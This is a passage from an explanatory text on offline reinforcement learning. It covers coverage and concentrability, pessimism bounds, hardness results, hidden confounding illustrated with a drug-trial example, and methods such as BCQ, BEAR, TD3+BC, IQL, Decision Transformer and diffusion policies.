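If the final policy has an error rate of 0.001 on the states it visits, its expected number of mistakes over 100 decisions is Hε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. This procedure is not offline learning, because the policy must run repeatedly during training and an expert must be available to correct it.

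The bound of Hε also covers only the number of mistakes, regardless of how much harm each one does. For a general measure of cost, Ross and colleagues bound the extra cost by uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The value of u is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but it may be as large as H when a mistake cannot be undone, and the bound is then H²ε again. At least in the worst case, corrections on the policy's own states therefore offer the least protection when mistakes are irreversible.

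An offline reinforcement learner usually has less information than the clone in this analysis, which is given the correct action for every logged state. The offline learner gets only the actions taken and the rewards that followed. It is also designed to depart from the logged behaviour, which makes unfamiliar states more likely.

### When ordinary algorithms succeed

Despite the Hopper results, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found several ordinary algorithms that could learn complex tasks from a fixed log. For each of 60 Atari games, they trained five agents with deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, and saved everything each agent experienced in a log of 50 million transitions. They then trained new agents on these logs alone, with nothing to keep the new policies close to the logged behaviour.

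On their scale, random play scores 0% and a fully trained online DQN agent scores 100%. The results depended heavily on the algorithm.

| Offline algorithm | Median score over 60 games | Games in which it beat fully trained DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original version | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of possible returns as well as their average | 118.9% | 45 |
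| Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), which trains random mixtures of many value estimates | 123.8% | 49 |

The original DQN performed worse than the agent that had produced its data, as the Hopper results would suggest. But it outperformed that agent when only its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, was replaced. One standard algorithm's failure on a dataset is therefore weak evidence that others will fail on it.

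The logs were also unusually favourable. They recorded each agent's whole development from beginner to skilled player, including its mistakes. DQN takes some actions at random while it collects data, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the logs are likely to include most of the alternative actions in commonly visited situations. No log could include every possible setting of a robot's joints.

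Agarwal and colleagues tested how the size and quality of the data affected performance on five of the games. With a random tenth of each log, QR-DQN and REM still performed about as well as fully trained DQN on most of them, but with a hundredth, their performance collapsed. They also tried using only the first 20 million of the 200 million game frames, from when the original agents still played fairly poorly. The two algorithms still beat the best policy in this data on most games. Ordinary algorithms evidently need plenty of data, but it doesn't have to come from expert play if it is varied enough.

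Standard algorithms can fail even on Atari when the log is narrower. Agarwal and colleagues cite a benchmark by Fujimoto, Conti and others in which these algorithms did badly on data from a single, partly trained DQN agent.

The same pattern appears in simulated robotics. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the final-buffer experiment on three robot tasks and added TD3, a successor to DDPG that counters overestimation by using the lower of two value estimates. Trained offline on a million varied steps, TD3 clearly beat both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data, and roughly matched BCQ. In earlier tests by Kumar and colleagues, who used TD3 as their ordinary baseline, it performed far worse than BEAR on a million steps from one partly trained policy and failed on data from a near-optimal policy. Both studies used a similar number of steps, so the difference is more likely due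 to the variety of the data than the amount.

The Atari scores also depended on information from outside the log. The offline agents got worse after a certain amount of training, and Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop by testing them in the games. They acknowledge that truly offline learning would have to make this decision from the data alone. A bad test run in a video game harms no one, but doing the same in a hospital would mean trying several versions of a policy on patients.

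## What must a dataset contain for a good policy to be learnable?

Ordinary algorithms generally did better on the varied Atari logs than on logs from a single policy. Theorists describe this difference in terms of coverage, the extent to which a dataset contains the states and actions a given policy would visit.

### Measuring coverage

Let μ(s, a) be the share of the log's entries that show action a in state s. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy π would spend on the same pair, usually with later steps discounted. The concentrability coefficient of π is the largest ratio between the two:

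C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If a policy would spend 20% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 2% of the log, its coefficient is at least 10. If the log lacks the pair, the coefficient is infinite. The behaviour policy has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible, because it visits pairs in the same proportions as they appear in the log.

In the earlier log with the junction M, each of the four moves makes up a quarter of the entries. Counting every step equally, the best policy from A spends half its steps on the move to M and half on the move to the goal, so its coefficient is 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. Suppose M also has a third, worthless exit that does not appear in the log. The best policy's coefficient is still 2, but any policy that uses the third exit has an infinite coefficient.

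All-policy coverage requires a bounded coefficient for every policy, which this log does not have. Single-policy (or partial) coverage requires one only for a single good policy, usually the optimal one, whose coefficient is written C⋆. Single-policy coverage is much more realistic, since all-policy coverage in a hospital would require records of patients who received ten times the normal dose.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses C⋆ to place datasets on a scale. At C⋆ = 1 the log comes from an expert, and imitation works well. At the other end are logs that cover every state-action pair. If every pair makes up at least a share m of the data, no policy's coefficient can exceed 1/m. But even for a log spread evenly over 1,000 states and 10 actions, that bound is 10,000.

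Coverage is measured over single steps, so it is far easier to achieve than coverage of whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie (2025) illustrate this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* with a problem that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy chooses at random, so over 20 decisions a particular sequence of actions comes up about once in a million episodes. Yet each action makes up half the log, so no policy has a coefficient above 2. Relying on single-step coverage requires the Markov property.

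### Pessimism in a choice between two actions

A dataset's coverage of a good policy doesn't help if the learning algorithm tends to choose actions with little or no data. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means valuing each action at the low end of the range consistent with the data.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. A log contains 1,000 uses of action A, with an average reward of 0.6, and a single use of action B, which earned 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far an average of n independent results is likely to exceed the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

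true mean ≥ average − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With δ = 0.05 for each action, the lower bounds are as follows.

| Action | Uses | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 | −0.22 |

A learner that compares averages picks B, while a pessimistic learner picks A because B's lower bound is below the lowest possible reward. A bound that low provides no useful information, so B's single success doesn't help the pessimistic learner. Eight successes in a row would raise B's bound to 0.57, just above A's.

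The pessimistic choice may still be wrong, since B could be worth 1, but its loss compared with A is limited. If the bounds hold, the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as A's. A's lower bound is at most 0.08 below A's true value, provided that A's average is no more than 0.04 too low. The loss compared with A is therefore at most 0.08, twice A's margin, however uncertain B's value is.

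Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the log has no such protection. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always earns 0.5, while every other action earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of the inferior actions appear once each in the log, there is a 94% chance that at least one earned 1 and looks best. They prove that choosing by averages can lose almost 0.3 in reward per decision even when the best action makes up over 90% of a large log.

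Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this failure spurious correlation. The maximum in Q-learning introduces the same bias towards overrated actions. Pessimism removes this source of loss, but not what they call intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data about the best action. Online learners often do the opposite and add a bonus for uncertainty, because trying a poorly known action shows them what it does.

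Pessimism is not always the best strategy either. If the logged decision-maker chose the best action more than half the time, picking the most common action is better. Its expected loss shrinks exponentially as the log grows, while the guaranteed bound on pessimism's loss shrinks only with the square root of the log's size. But when the best action makes up less than half the log, picking the most common one can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, in this simple setting, no single penalty size is optimal in both cases. With a very large penalty, the pessimistic method just picks the most common action, and with no penalty it picks the one with the highest average reward.

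### The guarantee for sequences of decisions

In their 2020 tutorial, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial conditions on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Guarantees for fitted Q-iteration did exist, but they assumed all-policy coverage as well as a strong condition on the value functions. Later that year, Jin and colleagues published a guarantee without the coverage assumption. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, plans backwards from the last of H steps:

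1. For each state and action, use the log to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a) that is at least as large as the error in this estimate.
3. Choose the action with the highest remaining value in each state.
4. Use these lower values as the targets for the step before.

If the penalties are large enough for all states and actions at once, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

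J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 × E[ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H ],

where the average is over the states and actions that the optimal policy π⋆ would visit. This is the two-action argument extended to a whole path. Suppose there are 10 steps with rewards of at most 1, and the penalty at each step of the optimal path is 0.05. The loss is then at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, out of a possible return of 10. Large penalties away from that path add nothing to the bound.

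The optimal policy may reach states or take actions that the log hardly covers, which makes the bound useless. However, Rashidinejad and colleagues note that their analysis also works for comparison policies that are not optimal. The log always covers the behaviour policy that produced it, so with enough data a pessimistic learner should do nearly as well as that policy. This is much more reassuring if the log came from good doctors than if it came from random exploration. The guarantee also applies only to the average return, which may leave out rare harms.

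The amount of data needed can be large. For a problem with S states and N logged transitions, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that is proportional to

√( S C⋆ / ((1 − γ)⁵ N) ),

leaving out logarithmic factors. With 100 states, C⋆ = 2 and γ = 0.9, bringing this expression down to 1 takes 20 million transitions, when the highest possible return is 10. Their lower bound for any algorithm gives about 100,000 for the same numbers. Both figures ignore constants and describe worst cases, but the gap between them leaves room for better algorithms or sharper proofs.

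Finding a valid penalty is harder in large problems because most states never appear in the log. Jin and colleagues derive one for linear Markov decision processes, in which transition probabilities and expected rewards are linear functions of known features. If the log covers the optimal path in feature space, their bound halves each time the number of trajectories quadruples. Neural networks have no such ready-made error bound. Practical algorithms implement pessimism with approximate penalties or limits on the policy, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

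### Why coverage is sometimes not enough

Large problems need a class of candidate value functions, such as all linear functions of some features or the functions a given network can compute. Realizability means that the class contains the correct function. In ordinary supervised learning, realizability and good data are typically enough. Bellman completeness is a stronger condition. It requires that applying the Q-learning update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Without it, a round of fitted Q-iteration may have targets that no candidate can match, however much data there is. Adding even one function to the class can break completeness.

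Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied whether the weaker condition is enough for offline learning. They assume that the Q-function of every policy is linear in d known features, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these assumptions, ordinary linear regression works well for a single decision. For H decisions, however, some problems need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples just to estimate the value of a policy. With 10 features, that is about 10 million samples for 10 decisions and 95 trillion for 20.

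These problems have only two actions and few states, but they are hard because errors grow at every step back from the end. The same bound applies to finding a good policy. To show this, Wang and colleagues add an opening choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. The learner can't choose well without knowing the hard problem's value.

The result left open whether concentrability would be enough, because covering every direction in feature space is weaker than covering every state and action that a policy might visit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) showed that concentrability is not enough. In the paper's examples, all policies have concentrability coefficients of at most 16, and the learner has two candidate functions, which include the correct Q-function for every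 policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least with the cube root of the number of states. With fewer, its loss can be a fixed fraction of the highest possible return. The cube root of 10¹⁸ is a million, and a problem with images as states can have far more than 10¹⁸ states.

The difficulty here comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, where the log includes states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations that the learner cannot separate from the real dynamics. A log collected by running actual policies can't contain unreachable states, but it can overrepresent very unlikely ones. For such logs, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states, or exponentially with the concentrability limit or the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

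These are worst-case results about specially constructed problems. They rule out any general guarantee that a log with good coverage and a sufficiently flexible network will produce a good policy, although a typical robot or hospital dataset may still be enough to learn one. The successes on Atari suggest that many problems are easier than these worst cases.

### What theorists have proved since

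Some later results are positive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* set out in 2022 to relax both of the usual assumptions, all-policy coverage and Bellman completeness, together. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, found that the form of the log also matters. Foster and colleagues had assumed that the learner receives separate transitions. If it receives whole trajectories instead, all-policy coverage and linear Q-functions for every policy are enough. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, the number of steps and the concentrability limit, regardless of the number of states. A log can therefore be more useful if it records which transitions belong to the same trajectory.

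*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that single-policy coverage is insufficient even with Bellman completeness and a function class that contains Q⋆. In the paper's example, the learner first chooses between two routes. Both have almost the same value if the learner then acts optimally, but on one of them the log never shows the final action that earns the reward. The learner can narrow down the value function and still not know which route leads to the part of the problem where it knows how to act. The routes' first rewards differ by a small amount Δ, and using them to tell the routes apart takes a number of samples that grows with 1/Δ², which is 10,000 when Δ = 0.01. In longer versions of the problem, the difficulty remains even when the learner has whole trajectories.

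Liu and colleagues separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of choosing a policy that works under all the value functions still consistent with the data. They give three conditions for controlling each part, and learning is possible when any condition for the first is paired with any condition for the second. For example, choosing a policy becomes manageable if the best action is better than the others by a clear margin, or if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. They also give the first analysis of how much data conservative Q-learning needs in problems too large for a table of values.

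| What the log covers | What the learner can assume about values | Is a reasonable amount of data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | Bellman completeness | Yes |
| All directions in feature space | Linear Q-functions for all policies | No (Wang and colleagues) |
| All policies, as separate transitions | Candidates include the Q-functions of all policies | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| All policies, as whole trajectories | Linear Q-functions for all policies | Yes (Tkachuk and Weisz) |
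| The optimal policy | Linear rewards and transitions | Yes (Jin and colleagues) |
| The optimal policy | Candidates include Q⋆, with Bellman completeness | No (Liu and colleagues) |
| The optimal policy | The same, with a clear margin for the best action | Yes (Liu and colleagues) |

Some form of coverage appears in every row. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), without coverage the amount of data needed can still depend on the number of states, even when Bellman completeness holds. Nobody can calculate C⋆ from a log alone, because it depends on where an unknown optimal policy would go. The theorems describe when learning can work, but a developer can rarely use them to certify a particular dataset.

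### Hidden confounding

All these guarantees also assume that the log shows what an action would do if the new policy took it. This assumption fails when the original decision-maker acted on information missing from the log. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) defines an unmeasured confounder as an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and the reward. Because the logged action carries information about this variable, the average outcome after an action differs from the action's effect.

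Suppose a doctor can see whether a patient's illness is mild or severe, but the log doesn't include severity. A drug raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, and the doctor gives it mostly to severe cases.

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild cases | 100 patients, 90% recover | 900 patients, 80% recover |
| 1,000 severe cases | 900 patients, 40% recover | 100 patients, 30% recover |
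| All cases, as logged | 1,000 patients, 45% recover | 1,000 patients, 75% recover |

In the log, the drug appears to reduce the recovery rate by 30 percentage points. A policy learned from this apparent effect would never give the drug, and 55% of patients would recover, compared with 60% under the doctor and 65% if every patient received the drug. Even a behavior-cloned policy that gave the drug to a random half of patients would match the doctor's 60%.

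Coverage is excellent here because each action makes up half the log, and pessimism doesn't correct the error. With 1,000 patients per action, the lower bounds on the recovery rate are 0.41 with the drug and 0.71 without it. With a million per action, the bounds are only about 0.001 below the observed rates, so the learner favors the wrong action with almost no statistical uncertainty. No algorithm could do better from this log alone, because a harmful drug that cut every patient's chance of recovery from 75% to 45% would produce the same records if the doctor gave it to half of them at random.

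Jin and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that logged rewards and next states depend only on the recorded state and action, in the same way as in the real problem. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) states that data from a competent policy with good coverage of the actions should lead to near-optimal policies if there are no hidden confounders, but if there are, adding more good-quality data does not help. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) states that in problems with several steps, a hidden variable can also affect the next state, so the learner may be wrong about where its actions lead as well as the rewards they bring.

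Recording the missing variable would solve the problem, but only if someone knows which variable is missing. Randomising decisions during data collection also works, because the actions then don't depend on the patient, but it requires experimenting on the real system.

A third option is to use an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only through its effect on the action. In Shao's airline example, fuel costs raise ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly. If a rise in fuel costs adds $20 to a ticket and the airline then sells 100 fewer seats, each extra dollar reduces sales by about five seats. The holiday season no longer distorts the estimate, because it is unrelated to fuel costs. But Shao warns that real data may not meet the strong assumptions behind such methods. For instance, if expensive fuel also makes customers poorer, sales will fall for a second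 reason and the estimate will be wrong.

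## How can a policy be kept close to the behaviour in the data?

Ordinary Q-learning fails offline mainly because its updates use guessed values for actions that don't appear in the data. Restricting the learner to policies close to the logged behaviour avoids most of these guesses, but it also rules out any better policy that differs more from that behaviour.

In the earlier example with one state, overestimating the value of the unlogged action b raised the estimated value of action a from 10 to 19. If the maximum includes only logged actions, the update becomes Q(a) ← 1 + 0.9 × Q(a), which settles at the correct 10. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that, in finite problems where outcomes don't depend on chance, Q-learning with this restriction finds the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs, provided the log consists of whole trajectories. From any logged state,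 that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

This rule fails for a robot with continuous controls. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the data usually contain only one action for each logged state. Practical methods therefore need a looser definition of closeness.

### Choosing among plausible actions

BCQ, the method of Fujimoto and colleagues, learns what a plausible action looks like. It trains a generative model, a network that produces random samples resembling its training data. Given a state, this model proposes actions similar to those in the log. For each logged transition, BCQ then computes a target as follows:

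1. Draw n candidate actions for the next state s′ from the generative model.
2. Let a second network, the perturbation network, shift each candidate by at most Φ in the direction that raises its estimated value.
3. Estimate the value of each candidate with two Q-networks, and combine the results as λ × (lower estimate) + (1 − λ) × (higher estimate).
4. Set the target to r + γ × (the highest combined value).

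The third step adds some pessimism. Suppose λ = 0.75, and the two networks estimate the value of one candidate at 8 and 12, but both estimate another at 9.5. The combined values are 9 and 9.5, so the second candidate is chosen, although the first has the higher average. The networks' estimates tend to differ most where data are scarce, so this step favours actions that lead to states that are well represented in the data.

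How far BCQ can depart from the log depends on n, the number of candidate actions it samples, and Φ, the limit on how much it can adjust each one. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it takes whatever action the generative model proposes, which amounts to behavioural cloning. With a very large n and a Φ that spans the whole range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on 100,000 transitions from an expert controller that they had made to act at random 30% of the time, with noise added to its other actions. Behavioural cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning both did poorly on these data, while BCQ clearly outperformed the degraded expert. BCQ also matched or beat the behaviour policy in the three Hopper experiments where DDPG had failed.

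BCQ did less well in tests by Kumar and colleagues. On a million transitions from a partly trained policy, it often scored about the same as behaviour cloning. They argue that its constraint is too strict because its generative model reproduces how often each action occurs as well as which actions occur.

A policy can be required to match the distribution of actions in the data, or only to stay within its support, the set of actions that the log shows reasonably often. Staying within the support is a weaker requirement because it excludes unfamiliar actions but leaves the learner free to choose among familiar ones. Suppose a log shows ten actions equally often in some state, and one of them earns 1 while the others earn 0. A policy that has to match the distribution earns 0.1 on average, while one that only has to stay within the support can always take the best action and earn 1.

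BEAR, the method of Kumar and colleagues, builds on this distinction. In theory, it allows any policy that never takes an action to which the behaviour policy gives a probability below ε. They bound the eventual loss in value by

γCδ / (1 − γ)² + b / (1 − γ),

where C measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the data, δ is the error from each round of updates, and b is the loss per step from excluding the optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 90Cδ + 10b. A lower ε admits rarer actions, which reduces b but increases C.

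The behaviour policy's probabilities are usually unknown, so BEAR compares samples instead. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is small when actions drawn from the new policy resemble logged actions about as much as each set resembles itself. With many samples, MMD would compare the full distributions. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, a small number of samples made it behave more like a comparison of supports, and four samples worked slightly better than ten. Each round of training has two parts:

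1. Draw several actions for the next state from the current policy, and use the best of their estimated values in the target for the Q-networks.
2. Adjust the policy to maximise the lowest estimate from the Q-networks, while keeping the average MMD below 0.05.

BEAR consistently beat BCQ on the medium-quality data. A version that matched distributions instead of support did worse on these data, as expected from the argument about support. But BEAR's performance sometimes declined in long training runs, and it can fail completely on other tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) lists results for three sets of human demonstrations with a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, BEAR scored 0 on all three, while cloning scored between 38 and 65.

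### Penalising departures from the log

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dispensed with the generative model. They started with TD3 and added a behavioural cloning term to the actor's objective. The resulting method, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise the average over the log of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term rewards actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises the squared distance from the logged action a. If actions range from −1 to 1, the penalty for each control is at most 4, but the size of Q depends on the designer's choice of reward units. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

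λ = α / (average size of Q in the data), with α = 2.5.

Suppose that in some state the logged action is 0.2, and the estimated values average 100 and rise by 20 for each unit increase in the action. The weight α then determines the policy's action as follows.

| Setting | Action with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Cloning term only | 0.20 |
| α = 1 | 0.30 |
| α = 2.5 | 0.45 |
| α = 4 | 0.60 |
| No cloning term | 1.00 |

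If every reward were ten times as large, λ would be a tenth as large, so these actions would stay the same. Without the cloning term, the policy chooses actions at the edge of the permitted range, as policies trained offline with ordinary algorithms often do.

The rest of the training step is the same as in TD3. *SelfBC* (2024) gives the target for both Q-networks as r + γ × the lower of their two estimates for the policy's own action in s′, with a little random noise added to the action. Training can still rely on the value of an action that nobody took, but the penalty makes the policy less likely to choose actions far from the data.

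Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 datasets of simulated running robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning. It averaged 65 per dataset, compared with 40 for cloning. Training took 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning (CQL) took over four hours. Changing α between 2 and 3 made almost no difference to the scores, but performance on some tasks started to fall at 1 and at 4.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that, with every offline method they tested, a policy's worst episode out of ten was often far below its average score, even when that average was good. TD3 policies trained online varied much less. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so its own randomness can't explain the difference. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies sometimes reach states missing from the log and generalise badly there. They see this as a reason to doubt offline learning in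 safety-critical uses.

### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, trains its value estimates using only logged actions. It estimates the value of the best logged actions with a statistic called an expectile. Using the next logged action in the target would also avoid unlogged actions, but it would only give the value of the behaviour policy.

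An expectile is a kind of lopsided average. The ordinary average of some numbers is the value m that minimises the sum of squared errors. The expectile at level τ (tau) also minimises squared errors, but it gives weight τ to errors for numbers above m and weight 1 − τ to errors for numbers below it:

loss = |τ − 1(x < m)| × (x − m)²,

where 1(x < m) is 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. If the logged actions in a state have values 0 and 10 equally often, the expectile at τ = 0.9 is the m for which 0.9 × (10 − m) = 0.1 × m. This gives m = 9. At τ = 0.5, the two sides have equal weight and m is 5, the ordinary average.

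The result also depends on how often the log shows the better action.

| Share of logged actions worth 10 (the rest are worth 0) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the highest value among the logged actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that IQL then approaches the best values achievable with those actions. Training also becomes harder as τ rises, so they used τ = 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for running robots.

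IQL keeps a separate function V(s) for the value of a state. In each training step it

1. moves V(s) towards the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over logged actions;
2. moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), using the ordinary squared error.

The separate value function keeps IQL from overestimating an action that sometimes has a lucky outcome. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and a state worth 0 otherwise. Ignoring rewards and discounting, the action is worth 5. An expectile taken directly over these outcomes at τ = 0.9 gives 9. IQL applies the expectile only to the choice among actions in the first step and averages over outcomes in the second, so its estimate is 5.

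These steps produce values but no policy. To get one, IQL uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a form of cloning that gives better actions more weight. It maximises the average over the log of

exp( β (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) × log π(a | s).

An action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the state's estimated value. In the example with equally common actions worth 0 and 10, V is 9 and the advantages are −9 and 1. With β = 0, both actions have the same weight, so the result is plain cloning. With β = 0.1, the policy picks the better action 73% of the time, and with β = 1, almost always. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that a loss like TD3+BC's can also be used to extract a policy from IQL's values.

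Kostrikov and colleagues' main test was AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. In the larger mazes, the log contains few or no good complete routes, so the learner has to stitch parts of routes together, as in the earlier example with the junction M. Out of a possible 600 points across six datasets, IQL scored 378, CQL 304, TD3+BC 164 and cloning 100. On the two datasets for the largest maze, IQL scored 40 and 48, while TD3+BC scored almost nothing.

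IQL thus improved on the logged routes without estimating the value of any unlogged action during training. Because the policy is a neural network, however, it may still output an unlogged action at run time if it reaches a state that the log doesn't contain.

### Asking for an outcome

Another method drops value estimates and treats the problem as prediction. Each logged trajectory is an example of how to get the result it got, so a model can learn which action usually comes before a given result. The user then specifies a good result, and the model predicts the actions to take.

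*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to this task. It represents each trajectory as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from that step to the end. In training, the model predicts each logged action from the recent part of the sequence. When the policy runs, the user sets a target return, say 10. If the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target to 7 and the model predicts the next action.

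This procedure involves no bootstrapping, so value errors can't build up from round to round. Chen and colleagues tested it using a random 1% of the logs for four Atari games, and ordinary algorithms had done very poorly with that little data. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, Decision Transformer scored 268 on Breakout, compared with 211 for CQL and 17 for QR-DQN. It scored about the same as CQL on two other games but much worse on Qbert, with 15 against CQL's 104.

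Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, examined how much of this success depends on the transformer. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. For each logged state, the procedure selects an outcome ω that followed, such as a later state or the average future reward, and trains the policy to maximise

log π(a | s, ω).

A simple network with two hidden layers performed about as well as more complex methods on most tasks. The choice of outcome mattered much more. On AntMaze, RvS averaged 54 out of 100 when the outcome was a location in the maze and 26 when it was a reward. Decision Transformer, which also uses rewards, averaged 20. The comparison favours the location version, because the user has to know where the goal is. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists later variants of Decision Transformer that also change the model's input. One adds a short demonstration of the task,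 and another replaces the return with information about future states.

Asking a model for a high return can fail when success requires stitching. Suppose the earlier log with the junction M also includes a side exit at A that earns 0.5. One traveller from A went through M and ended with 0, and another took the side exit. A model asked for the highest return achieved from A will take the side exit, because the only successful traveller from A did so. Q-learning will go to M instead, because it finds that moving there is worth 0.9.

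This weakness does not always appear. Chen and colleagues trained their model on random walks through a small network of points, and it produced the shortest paths when they asked for the highest likely return at every point. The random walks presumably already included most useful combinations. On AntMaze, location targets did about as well as the best value-based method that Emmons and colleagues tested, possibly because nearby locations require similar movements. Reward targets did much worse in the larger mazes, scoring below 8.

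Requesting a return is also an unreliable way to control a policy. Emmons and colleagues trained a model on data from one mediocre and one expert walking controller. When they requested a score of 100, the model scored about 70, and when they requested 110, it scored about 105. The model could imitate either controller but nothing in between. Since nobody could have predicted this jump from the requests, the researchers tuned the target score for each task, which requires running the policy.

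A more serious problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, each making up a third of the log. One always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but loses 6 otherwise, an average of −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble but never earns exactly 1. Among the logged cases that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and a third took the gamble and won. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so it averages

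2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. In an experiment by Paster and colleagues, Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while CQL earned the full 1.0. They point out that most benchmark tasks hide this problem because they involve little chance. It matters much more in driving or conversation, and a medical log will contain patients who recovered despite a poor treatment.

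They also prove that for a request to be reliable, knowing that the requested outcome will happen must not help anyone predict how the world will respond to the next action. A return of 1 fails this test because it shows that the gamble paid off. Their remedy, ESPER, groups trajectories so that the group gives no information about luck, then replaces each return with the group's average. Winning and losing gambles share a group with an average return of −2.5, so a request for 1 leads only to the safe action. ESPER earned a return of 1.0 on the gambling task. On the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for Decision Transformer and 0.70 for CQL.

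### Logs with several distinct behaviours

All of these methods depend on how well a model can represent the logged behaviour. Suppose half the drivers in a log steer left around an obstacle (an action of −1) and half steer right (+1). A policy that outputs a single action and minimises its squared distance from the log will choose 0 and drive into the obstacle. The cloning term in TD3+BC has this flaw. A policy that outputs a bell curve over actions fits the data best with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It steers within 0.5 of straight ahead about 38% of the time, although no driver in the log did.

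Mixed logs are common, and *Expert or not?* (2025) warns that cloning can do poorly when they combine expert behaviour with behaviour irrelevant to the task. One remedy is to divide the range of actions into bins and predict a probability for each bin. In a group of simple control tasks, Emmons and colleagues found that this always did at least as well as predicting a bell curve over actions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of controls. Ten bins for each of eight joints make 100 million. *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that implicit models, which score possible actions, handle abrupt changes in behaviour and larger numbers of controls better than explicit models, which output an action directly.

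Since about 2023, many researchers have used diffusion and flow models, which are best known for generating images. To train a diffusion policy, they add random noise to logged actions and train a network to remove it. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plausible action remains. Some starting points lead to −1 and others to +1, so the policy can represent both ways around the obstacle without averaging them.

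A flow policy learns to move directly from noise to actions. It picks a random noise value z and a logged action a, and marks a point on the straight line between them:

x = (1 − t) z + t a, with t between 0 and 1.

A network then learns to predict the direction a − z from x, t and the state. To choose an action, the policy starts from a new noise value and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

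Both kinds of model may need many small steps for each decision, which is slow for a robot that acts many times a second. The extra steps also make it harder to train the policy for high value, because training has to trace the effect of every step on the final action. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) proposes a flow policy that acts in a single step and uses IQL's advantages to identify the better logged actions. An accurate model of a mixed log reproduces the bad drivers as faithfully as the good ones, so a value estimate or a requested outcome is still needed to select among them.

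### When the data are poor

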